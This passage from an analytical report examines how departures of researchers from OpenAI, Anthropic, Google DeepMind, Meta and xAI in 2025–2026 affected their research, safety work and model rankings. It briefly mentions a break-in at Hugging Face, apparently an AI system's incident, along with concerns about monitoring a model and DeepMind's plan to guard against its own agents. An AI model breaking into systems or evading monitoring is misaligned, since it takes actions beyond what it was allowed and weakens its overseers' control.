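OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not said what the violations were. In its statement of 9 October, it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

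Korbak says that OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. He adds in the letter that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he was carrying it out, and that he tried to follow them as they were at the time.

Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as hers. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

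Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, which meant sharing material with outsiders. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing the material, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with executives and board members. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

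All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring Astra. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers are defending their reputations. Wang's case seems to have had nothing to do with outside evaluators, which fits OpenAI's description of several separate violations better than a single campaign against people who worked with METR. Still, dismissing three safety staff in the same week, two of them just after an embarrassing investigation, would look suspicious at any company. Both accounts could also be partly true, since sharing information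 with an evaluator may break a confidentiality rule and also be useful safety work.

OpenAI does not seem to have said who took over the three researchers' work. Someone else can run Korbak's experiments, but the trust that he and Balesni had built with people at METR and at other companies will be harder to pass on. Finding a replacement quickly did little to reduce the loss for the inventors whose partners died, and giving METR a new contact may not help much either.

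### Fear among the colleagues who remain

Korbak et al. write that since the dismissals, their former colleagues at OpenAI have become afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. They argue that if conduct accepted last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang warned in a separate post that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

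This kind of harm is missing from the studies of scientists who died, because a colleague's death gives people no reason to fear for their own jobs. It can also happen when the person who left wasn't a star. Dismissing a junior employee could frighten a hundred others if they all thought they had been doing what that employee was dismissed for.

The harm would probably fall more on safety work than on capabilities research. People who investigate accidents or try to get rival companies to agree on a limit have to talk to outsiders, while people who make training runs cheaper seldom need to, and their company would usually prefer that they didn't. A cautious employee may now send a draft to the legal department and wait, or leave out the detail that an evaluator most needs.

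So far there is little evidence of a chilling effect, and it comes mainly from three former OpenAI employees who have a grievance against the company, though they presumably still have friends there. Forlini found signs of continuing controversy among the staff, which suggests that not all of them had fallen silent. OpenAI's denial that it punished anyone for speaking out might reassure some of them, and it would reassure more if the company explained which conduct it objected to, even without naming the people involved. The letter includes a similar request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups.

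Nobody can count the concerns employees decide not to raise, but a few indirect signs would be visible. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer signed a similar one next year, fear would be one explanation. Outside evaluators could also say whether OpenAI's staff had become slower or less frank in answering questions.

### Robinson and the safety reports

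David Robinson's resignation became public within days of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report of 3 October, which did not link his resignation to the dismissals. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products. He explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic*.

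Robinson's essay criticises OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error, and argues that it guarantees occasional failures, which are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face is one of his examples. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

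Trial and error is a sensible way to find faults when each failure is small enough to repair, but a nuclear plant operator can't wait for a meltdown to find a faulty valve. The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad the next failure could be. Robinson was well placed to have a view on this because his job was to describe the risks of each new product.

His departure could affect safety work without reducing the number of research papers. Outsiders rely on launch reports to learn which tests a company ran and what went wrong in them. OpenAI does not appear to have announced who will now lead work on these reports. The company will probably keep publishing them, so a better sign of any effect would be whether they still include unflattering results.

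Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving people at the company. This is partly due to fast hiring and turnover. Few of OpenAI's current staff can remember how the company handled safety before the spring of 2023. When someone like Robinson leaves, the company loses knowledge of why it adopted a particular test or promise, and those reasons may not be written down.

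### When a loss of research could become visible

By early December, Heidecke's departure had begun five months earlier, and those of Robinson and the three researchers about two months earlier. The departures are too recent to judge their effect on research. The Superalignment team's papers kept coming out for about two months after it broke up, and the decline among dead life scientists' coauthors took three to four years to become clear.

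AI research moves faster than medicine, so any loss should appear sooner, but probably not before 2027. Even then, it will be hard to attribute to one person's departure. If OpenAI publishes less about the readability of models' reasoning next year, that might be because Korbak and Balesni have gone, because Glaese has moved people to other projects, because colleagues have become wary of publishing, or because new models no longer write out their reasoning in a form worth studying. The field may lose little if the three researchers continue the same work elsewhere.

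### Coxon's resignation as a public warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September was a much smaller loss of research. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training. He does not seem to have led a team or the work behind a major result, so he was not a star like Dario Amodei or Leike. He worked on capabilities rather than safety and said he was leaving the industry, so his exit slightly reduced the number of people making AI systems more powerful.

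On X, Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc says he did not claim that the companies' safety work is fake. He thinks it is inadequate given the pressure they are under. He believes that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

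Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outsiders learned more about the state of alignment research from his reply than from the resignation, because he was responsible for the work and had no departure to justify. But he might not have written it that week if Coxon had not posted.

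The posts received millions of views on X, according to *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). Hundreds of people in the industry responded, some sceptically. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act. The investor Azeem Azhar argued that if Anthropic was honest about the risk, it would have to disclose it in the documents for its upcoming IPO. The IPO went ahead on 19 November and was the largest ever, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026), so the warning evidently did not deter investors.

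The timing probably helped Coxon get attention. On the same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, about the equations that describe moving fluids. Trahan had already proposed a law on advanced AI, so she did not need persuading. Coxon's resignation gave politicians and journalists an occasion to discuss a subject many of them already had in mind.

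The publicity a departure gets has little to do with how much research the lab loses. In February, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who had resigned publicly from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic and first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on filters against dangerous requests. He published a letter about the pressure to set aside what matters most, and said he planned to study poetry. Another was Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, who objected in *The New York Times* to advertising in ChatGPT. Judged by published safety research, Sharma's exit was a far bigger loss to Anthropic than Coxon's.

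A resignation is persuasive partly because the person gives something up. Coxon left a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he can only resign once, and he no longer has a say in what Anthropic does. Hubinger can keep warning people while doing the research, as long as Anthropic tolerates what he says. Leaving in protest therefore makes less sense for a safety researcher with rare skills than it did for Coxon, unless the company has stopped listening.

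### Whether the departures changed company policy

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced important safety measures that autumn. The order of events makes it tempting to give the departures the credit:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals the Hugging Face break-in; news of Heidecke's exit |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
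| 12 September | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to OpenAI |
| By 1 October | OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
| 3 October | News of Robinson's resignation |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model |

In the letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict what evaluators could see. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce. All four can publish independently, but each has to work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The breadth of those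 scopes and how often OpenAI redacts will determine whether evaluators get the access that Altman promised.

Altman made the promise more than two weeks before the dismissals, so they can't have caused it. They might have made the promise harder to break, because abandoning METR in November would have seemed to confirm what the researchers had said. But it is just as plausible that OpenAI would have signed the same agreements on the same day if all three had still worked there, and Korbak and Balesni might even have negotiated better terms.

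Twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. "Incident" normally means an accident or a security breach, so his statement doesn't rule out that resignations influenced him, but nothing public shows that they did.

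Pressure from people who stayed is at least as good an explanation. The title of Amodei's essay uses the language of the Pacing the Frontier petition, whose signatories included those 394 people at OpenAI. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing". An idea that one employee proposed and hundreds of others supported may have had more effect than any resignation, though a shared word is weak evidence of influence. The break-in at Hugging Face and the models' rapid progress could also have caused both the departures and the new policies.

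Even if Coxon helped cause the delay, the delay itself probably has little direct effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so most of the benefit will depend on how much security and alignment work the company does before January.

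## Google from the Transformer authors to the departures of 2026

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, returned in 2024 and left again in June 2026. He co-invented the Transformer design for language models, and after his return he helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of models. His moves are the closest thing the AI industry has to a repeated test of how much one star researcher matters to a lab. If Google's models depended heavily on him, they should have fallen behind after 2021, recovered after 2024 and fallen behind again after June 2026.

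The first two things happened, though each has other good explanations, and the third has not so far. Google's models had already slipped when Shazeer left, and four months later one of them ranked first on a leading independent index.

### The eight authors of the Transformer paper

Shazeer and seven colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. Earlier language models had mostly read a text one word at a time. The Transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which makes it much faster to train on modern chips. All eight authors have since left Google, according to TMTPost's *谷歌AI大地震*, an article on a Chinese technology site:

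| Author | Left Google | Went on to |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Found NEAR, which became a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | By 2019 | Found Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Found Inceptive, which designs medicines |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Join OpenAI |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | 2021 | Found Adept, then Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Found the chatbot company Character.AI |
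| Llion Jones | 2023 | Found Sakana AI in Tokyo |

Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani, in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Google's language research carried on without them. In April 2022, when Jones was the only Transformer author still there, the company presented PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3 and beat it on most tests. Shazeer was among PaLM's authors, so some of his work for Google came out after he had left, as happened with the Superalignment team's papers at OpenAI. Google could also keep using the Transformer, but so could everyone else, because the paper was public. Kaiser later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

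Google fell behind on products. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, helped build a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that Shazeer left, frustrated that Google was slow to turn it into a product. Shazeer was also suspected of writing an anonymous memo that described the company as bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse. Jones also said the bureaucracy had left him feeling unable to get anything done.

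Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Its reluctance to release a chatbot had helped drive Shazeer away, so his departure does not explain the whole delay. It may have lengthened the delay, since Google then had one fewer senior researcher pressing for a release.

### Shazeer's return and Gemini's recovery

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, released Gemini that December. According to TMTPost's *谷歌AI大换血，背后究竟发生了什么？*, Google's own results put the largest version ahead of GPT-4 on several tests, though critics later questioned some of the methods.

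In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team rejoined the company. Shazeer stayed for about 22 months, so Google paid roughly $120 million per month of his stay, although that money also covered the licence and the other people. The price reflects how much Google expected from him, not how much he contributed.

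He led Gemini's development with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, according to a Reuters report that TMTPost cites. The models did improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, did very well on public tests. Gemini 3 followed in November and outperformed all its rivals, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

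However, Gemini had started to catch up before Shazeer returned. On 1 August 2024, the day before Character.AI announced the deal, an experimental version of Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. QR Code Press' *Sundar Pichai has announced that the AI model development teams will be* quotes Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". He gave this as his reason for moving more teams into DeepMind.

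Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, may also deserve credit. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* describes Google as coming from behind to lead on some key tests under him. Google's chips and money probably helped too. Shazeer may well have contributed, but he was one of three leaders of a large programme that was already improving, so his share of the credit could be large or small.

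### Who left in June and August 2026

Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. He was to oversee OpenAI's research on AI model architecture, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Google's AI ambitions take a hit twice in a week?*. The next day, John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, as Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). Jumper and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

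Jumper reportedly has to take a year of garden leave, during which his old employer pays him not to work for a competitor. If so, neither lab will benefit from his work until mid-2027. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, soon followed him to Anthropic. Having them there may help him, as moving with colleagues seemed to help the stock analysts.

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper gave a public reason for leaving. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, doubts that money was the main attraction and thinks Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. AlphaFold's recent history supports Kahn's view. In July the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini. The programme had therefore lost many people to other work within the company before Jumper left.

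On 5 August, Google announced a larger change. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand DeepMind's daily operations to Kavukcuoglu and become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also said that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Vinyals and Quoc Le went with them.

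The new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. The summary of The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) wrongly states that Dean joined Anthropic.

Gemini had now lost all three of its leaders within seven weeks. But Google will lose less from Dean's exit than if he had gone to a rival. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, supplies it with computing power and plans to work with it on the systems that train AI models. Dean and Ghemawat, who have written code as a pair for almost 30 years, are also staying together.

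Hassabis's change of job probably affected research less than the headlines suggested. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis wrote in his note that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". The change may still affect the lab's independence. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, which Google denied.

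### Gemini 4 and the independent rankings

In May 2026, Pichai promised a major new model for June. It never came out, as Mills reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). Google skipped to the next generation and gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles from about ten tests. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found Argon disappointing in internal testing, but Google said this was inaccurate.

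Its successor, Carbon, took first place four weeks later with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The index had just changed, so 59 is not directly comparable with the earlier 53, but Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon on the new version. Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, scored 61 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models.

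| Date | Departures, appointments and releases | Google's place in independent rankings |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kavukcuoglu becomes Google's chief AI architect | Ahead on some key tests |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | First on Artificial Analysis' index for a short time |
| Early 2026 | David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, leaves to found Ineffable Intelligence | – |
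| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – |
| May 2026 | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June | – |
| 18–19 June 2026 | Shazeer leaves for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic | Best models often outside the top five |
| July 2026 | Three small Flash models; Gemini 3.5 Pro misses a second date | – |
| 5 August 2026 | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le leave; Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind's operations | Behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs |
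| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users | Among the top three labs |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon, for the public | Third |

Gemini 4 is not good evidence that the departed leaders didn't matter. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 by the start of August, and Hassabis named the model in his note to staff. Dean and Vinyals were still there for at least part of the work, and Shazeer probably helped with the early stages. The first model generation that Google starts without them will be a better test.

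### Whether weak models drove researchers away

A departure can weaken a lab, but a lab's weakness can also make people leave. Economists call the second possibility reverse causation when someone mistakes it for the first. At Google, the same events give three different answers depending on which dates one compares:

| Period | Change in Google's place | Apparent effect of the departures |
|---|---|---|
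| November 2025 to August 2026 | From first to sixth or seventh | Severe harm |
| June to August 2026 | From outside the top five to sixth or seventh | Little or none |
| June to November 2026 | From outside the top five to third | A benefit |

These positions are only a rough guide. The June position comes from several rankings of models, and the August position comes from a single ranking of companies. A lab can also drop down a ranking because a rival has just released something.

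The first comparison overstates the effect of the departures because it includes a decline that began before them. On 23 June, within a week of Shazeer's announcement, Kahn reported that Google had already lost its places near the top of the rankings. Kahn also noted that Google had not widely released a frontier model since February, while Anthropic had released two significant updates and a new class of model.

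A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble went back to the summer of 2025. Google was busy protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT, and gave too little priority to writing code, which proved crucial for AI agents. Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders at the time, so his presence did not prevent the mistake.

Shazeer's exit also doesn't explain the first missed deadline well. He announced it less than two weeks before the end of June, when a model due that month should have been almost finished. TMTPost attributes the delay to coding performance below Google's internal target, a problem that would have taken longer to develop. His exit could have contributed to the second missed deadline, in July, and to the decision to abandon the model.

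The third comparison is biased in the opposite direction. People often leave an organisation when it is doing unusually badly, and it usually recovers somewhat whether they leave or not. Economists call a version of this Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in the 1970s that people's earnings tend to fall just before they join a training programme. Their later recovery makes the training look more effective than it was. Google's recovery could likewise make the departures look harmless, or even helpful.

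Gemini 4's results fit the engineer's explanation better than one based on staff departures. The biggest improvements were in areas Google had neglected. On a test of command-line tasks, Argon scored 57%, against about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By August, Google had admitted that it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were focusing on it.

There is less evidence on whether the weak models caused the exits. Current and former employees told Nolan and Axios that being behind had hurt morale. They also mentioned pay, exhaustion and the chance to own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI before those companies went public. Some objected to an April agreement that let the US military use Gemini on classified networks.

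Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) also reports an effect in the opposite direction, with poor morale contributing to the delays. Google disputed this, saying that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job accepted. If a slump in performance were driving staff away in general, attrition should have risen. But Google's figures end in June and don't separate its best researchers from everyone else.

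Slow decisions at Google may also have delayed its models and made impatient researchers leave, even if their exits had no effect on the models. Employees still described the company to Kahn as bureaucratic and risk-averse, much as the anonymous memo had several years before.

Investors took the exits seriously. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after the June announcements and by about 4% on 5 August. Investors may have seen the exits as a sign that well-informed insiders thought Google was losing, so the falls do not show that they valued the researchers' future work at 4 or 5% of Alphabet.

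On balance, Google's weakness came before the departures and probably helped persuade some researchers to leave. There is little sign so far that the departures made it worse, but a gradual loss of ideas would not show yet, because by December 2026 Shazeer had been gone for less than six months.

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports the best figures on the wider flow of staff, which come from Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, which was recruiting heavily from its rivals, and 14% to OpenAI.

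DeepMind was still growing, but its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Differences in the companies' ages and growth rates explain part of the gap. Anthropic has more than doubled its research staff every year, so few of them have been there long enough to want a change.

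Nolan writes that DeepMind suffered a net loss of specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't establish a net loss, which also depends on how many people left and joined. If 100 people left and 200 joined, DeepMind would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their number would have fallen only if DeepMind had hired fewer than about 123 people for every 100 who left. The figures do suggest that such specialists were becoming a smaller share of the lab.

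The AlphaFold team shrank more clearly. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. According to TMTPost, the *Financial Times* had reported that about a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Zeki's count may include people who moved to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. DeepMind had broken up its most famous team but had not abandoned the field, since it was meanwhile gaining specialists in machine learning for science.

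Zeki's data are of little use for studying star researchers because they exclude managers and executives, and Shazeer, Jumper and Dean all held senior titles. The data also count every researcher equally, so hiring two new graduates would more than offset losing one Nobel laureate.

TMTPost gives a much more dramatic figure, that 10.8 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, but it doesn't name a source. Even if the figure is right, it partly reflects the sizes of the two labs. If staff at both were equally likely to switch, most of the moves would still be from the bigger lab.

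Staff also began leaving Google for Anthropic before Google's slump. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described the departures in June 2025, the same month Semafor reported that Google led on some key tests. Weak models can't have started the departures, though they may have made them worse.

### Alignment research at DeepMind

Nearly all the famous people who left worked on capabilities or on scientific uses of AI. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan led much of DeepMind's alignment research in 2025, and neither is among the departures that Nolan and Axios describe. This is only weak evidence that the alignment leadership stayed the same, because the press follows Nobel laureates more closely than the heads of safety teams.

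The main known loss is Alex Turner, who resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on the safety team. He left over the military agreement, not a shortage of computing power like the one at OpenAI. He had argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to recruit Dean as an ally. In 2025, Turner and four colleagues, including Shah, had published a method for training models to give the same answer whether or not a request contains flattery or a trick. DeepMind still has the method, but it has lost someone willing to object to senior management.

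DeepMind kept publishing alignment research through 2025. In April it released a 145-page plan for making very advanced AI safe, and in December a set of tools for studying the inner workings of its open Gemma models. In the summer of 2026 it presented a plan to protect itself from its own AI agents, and Hassabis released a safety framework. These publications show that the lab had not dropped the subject, but plans and frameworks are not research results. Turner's exit is also too recent to have affected many papers.

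Later counts of DeepMind's papers will not settle whether departures affected its output either. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Alignment researchers look for such weaknesses, so the rules may hold back their papers more than most.

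## Meta and xAI after most of a founding team left

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost nearly everyone who had built their first language models, whereas most of the people who had worked under Google's AI leaders stayed when those leaders left in 2026. Both Meta and xAI then hired new people and spent heavily on computing power. By September 2026, each had released a model that ranked just behind Anthropic's best, but both fell much further behind when the ranking switched to new tests in October.

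### The authors of the first Llama paper

Fourteen researchers wrote the February 2023 paper that introduced Llama, Meta's family of language models. By May 2025 only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar still worked at Meta, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Five of the 11 who left had gone to Mistral, a Paris start-up that two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, helped to found. Aurélien Rodriguez had joined Cohere, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*

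The exits did no obvious damage at first. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, and SemiAnalysis describes the company as the leader in models with downloadable weights until DeepSeek overtook it. The programme had also grown well beyond its founding team, and the Llama 3 paper listed several hundred contributors.

Llama 4 had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and outsiders soon noticed that Meta's published test results were misleading. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different tests and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

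Lample and Lacroix had been gone for about two years by then. A delay that long would fit a gradual loss of ideas, like the one among the medical-school coauthors. But a programme with hundreds of people can go wrong in many other ways in two years, and we can't know what the original authors would have built had they stayed.

### Hiring for Meta Superintelligence Labs

That April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent him a memo two days later, recommending a small team of exceptionally able people and a willingness to start from scratch. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang to run a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

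Sam Altman said that month that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. Neither was neutral, since Altman was trying to keep the staff Bosworth was trying to recruit.

In a later interview, translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang explains the small team by comparing AI research to digging for diamonds rather than building a skyscraper. If a few discoveries bring most of the benefit, one person who makes them can be worth more than a hundred who don't. The same reasoning implies that losing one such person could do serious harm, even to a company of Meta's size.

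Meta also broke up what remained of the Llama organisation. In May 2025 it put the models under a new unit, AGI Foundations. By August, according to The Next Web (2026), it had dissolved that unit and divided the lab into four groups, for language models, fundamental research, products and infrastructure. The newcomers therefore took over from colleagues who were still at Meta as well as from those who had left.

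### LeCun's exit and the change of direction

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He was a star researcher who had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. But his research was on world models, which are AI systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan ahead. He hoped they would go beyond language models like Llama.

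LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is continuing his research programme from Meta, according to LexisNexis' *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup*. AMI Labs raised $1 billion, and almost all its founding team came from Meta's research organisation. The research moved with LeCun, much as interpretability research moved from OpenAI to Anthropic with Chris Olah.

LeCun's account suggests that Meta changed direction before he left. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he told the *Financial Times*, and he called Wang "young and inexperienced". If Meta's new priorities led him to leave, they were not an effect of losing him.

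### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the lab opened. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18.

The 34-point jump overstates the new team's contribution. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, unlike Llama 4 Maverick. The method for training reasoning models was public by 2026, so another competent team could probably have gained many of those points.

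Meta's claim about efficiency is better evidence for the new team. Meta says its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026), which having more chips can't explain. However, this is the company's own estimate, and researchers everywhere had found ways to train models with less computing power in the intervening year.

Size probably explains more of the later progress. Meta trained Muse Wonder, released in October, at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3, both on the kinds of task Meta had focused on in the last stage of training and on kinds it had not. At the same score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger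 base model, the model that pre-training produces.

Meta also expects to roughly double its capital expenditure, from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Zuckerberg says that in late 2025, before anyone had seen the new lab's models, he discussed committing $100 billion or more.

The new lab also became less open. Muse Spark was the first Meta model of its kind without downloadable weights. Meta partly reversed this in August with Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores it at 35, against 57 for Meta's best closed model at the time. Outside researchers can therefore no longer study the inner workings of Meta's strongest models, which is a loss to alignment research even if Meta does as much of it as before.

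### xAI's twelve founders

xAI started in 2023 with 12 founders, Musk and 11 researchers and engineers. All 11 had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Most of them went in the last two months, as the dates in that article, The Decoder (2026) and AI Directory show:

| Date | Founders who had left since the previous date | Founders remaining, including Musk |
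|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | None | 12 |
| End of August 2025 | Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin | 9 |
| 20 January 2026 | Greg Yang | 8 |
| 11 February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba | 6 |
| End of February 2026 | Toby Pohlen | 5 |
| Mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | 3 |
| 28 March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | 1 |

Several of them held important posts. Kroiss led pre-training, Wu was responsible for foundation models and reasoning, and Zhang oversaw image generation.

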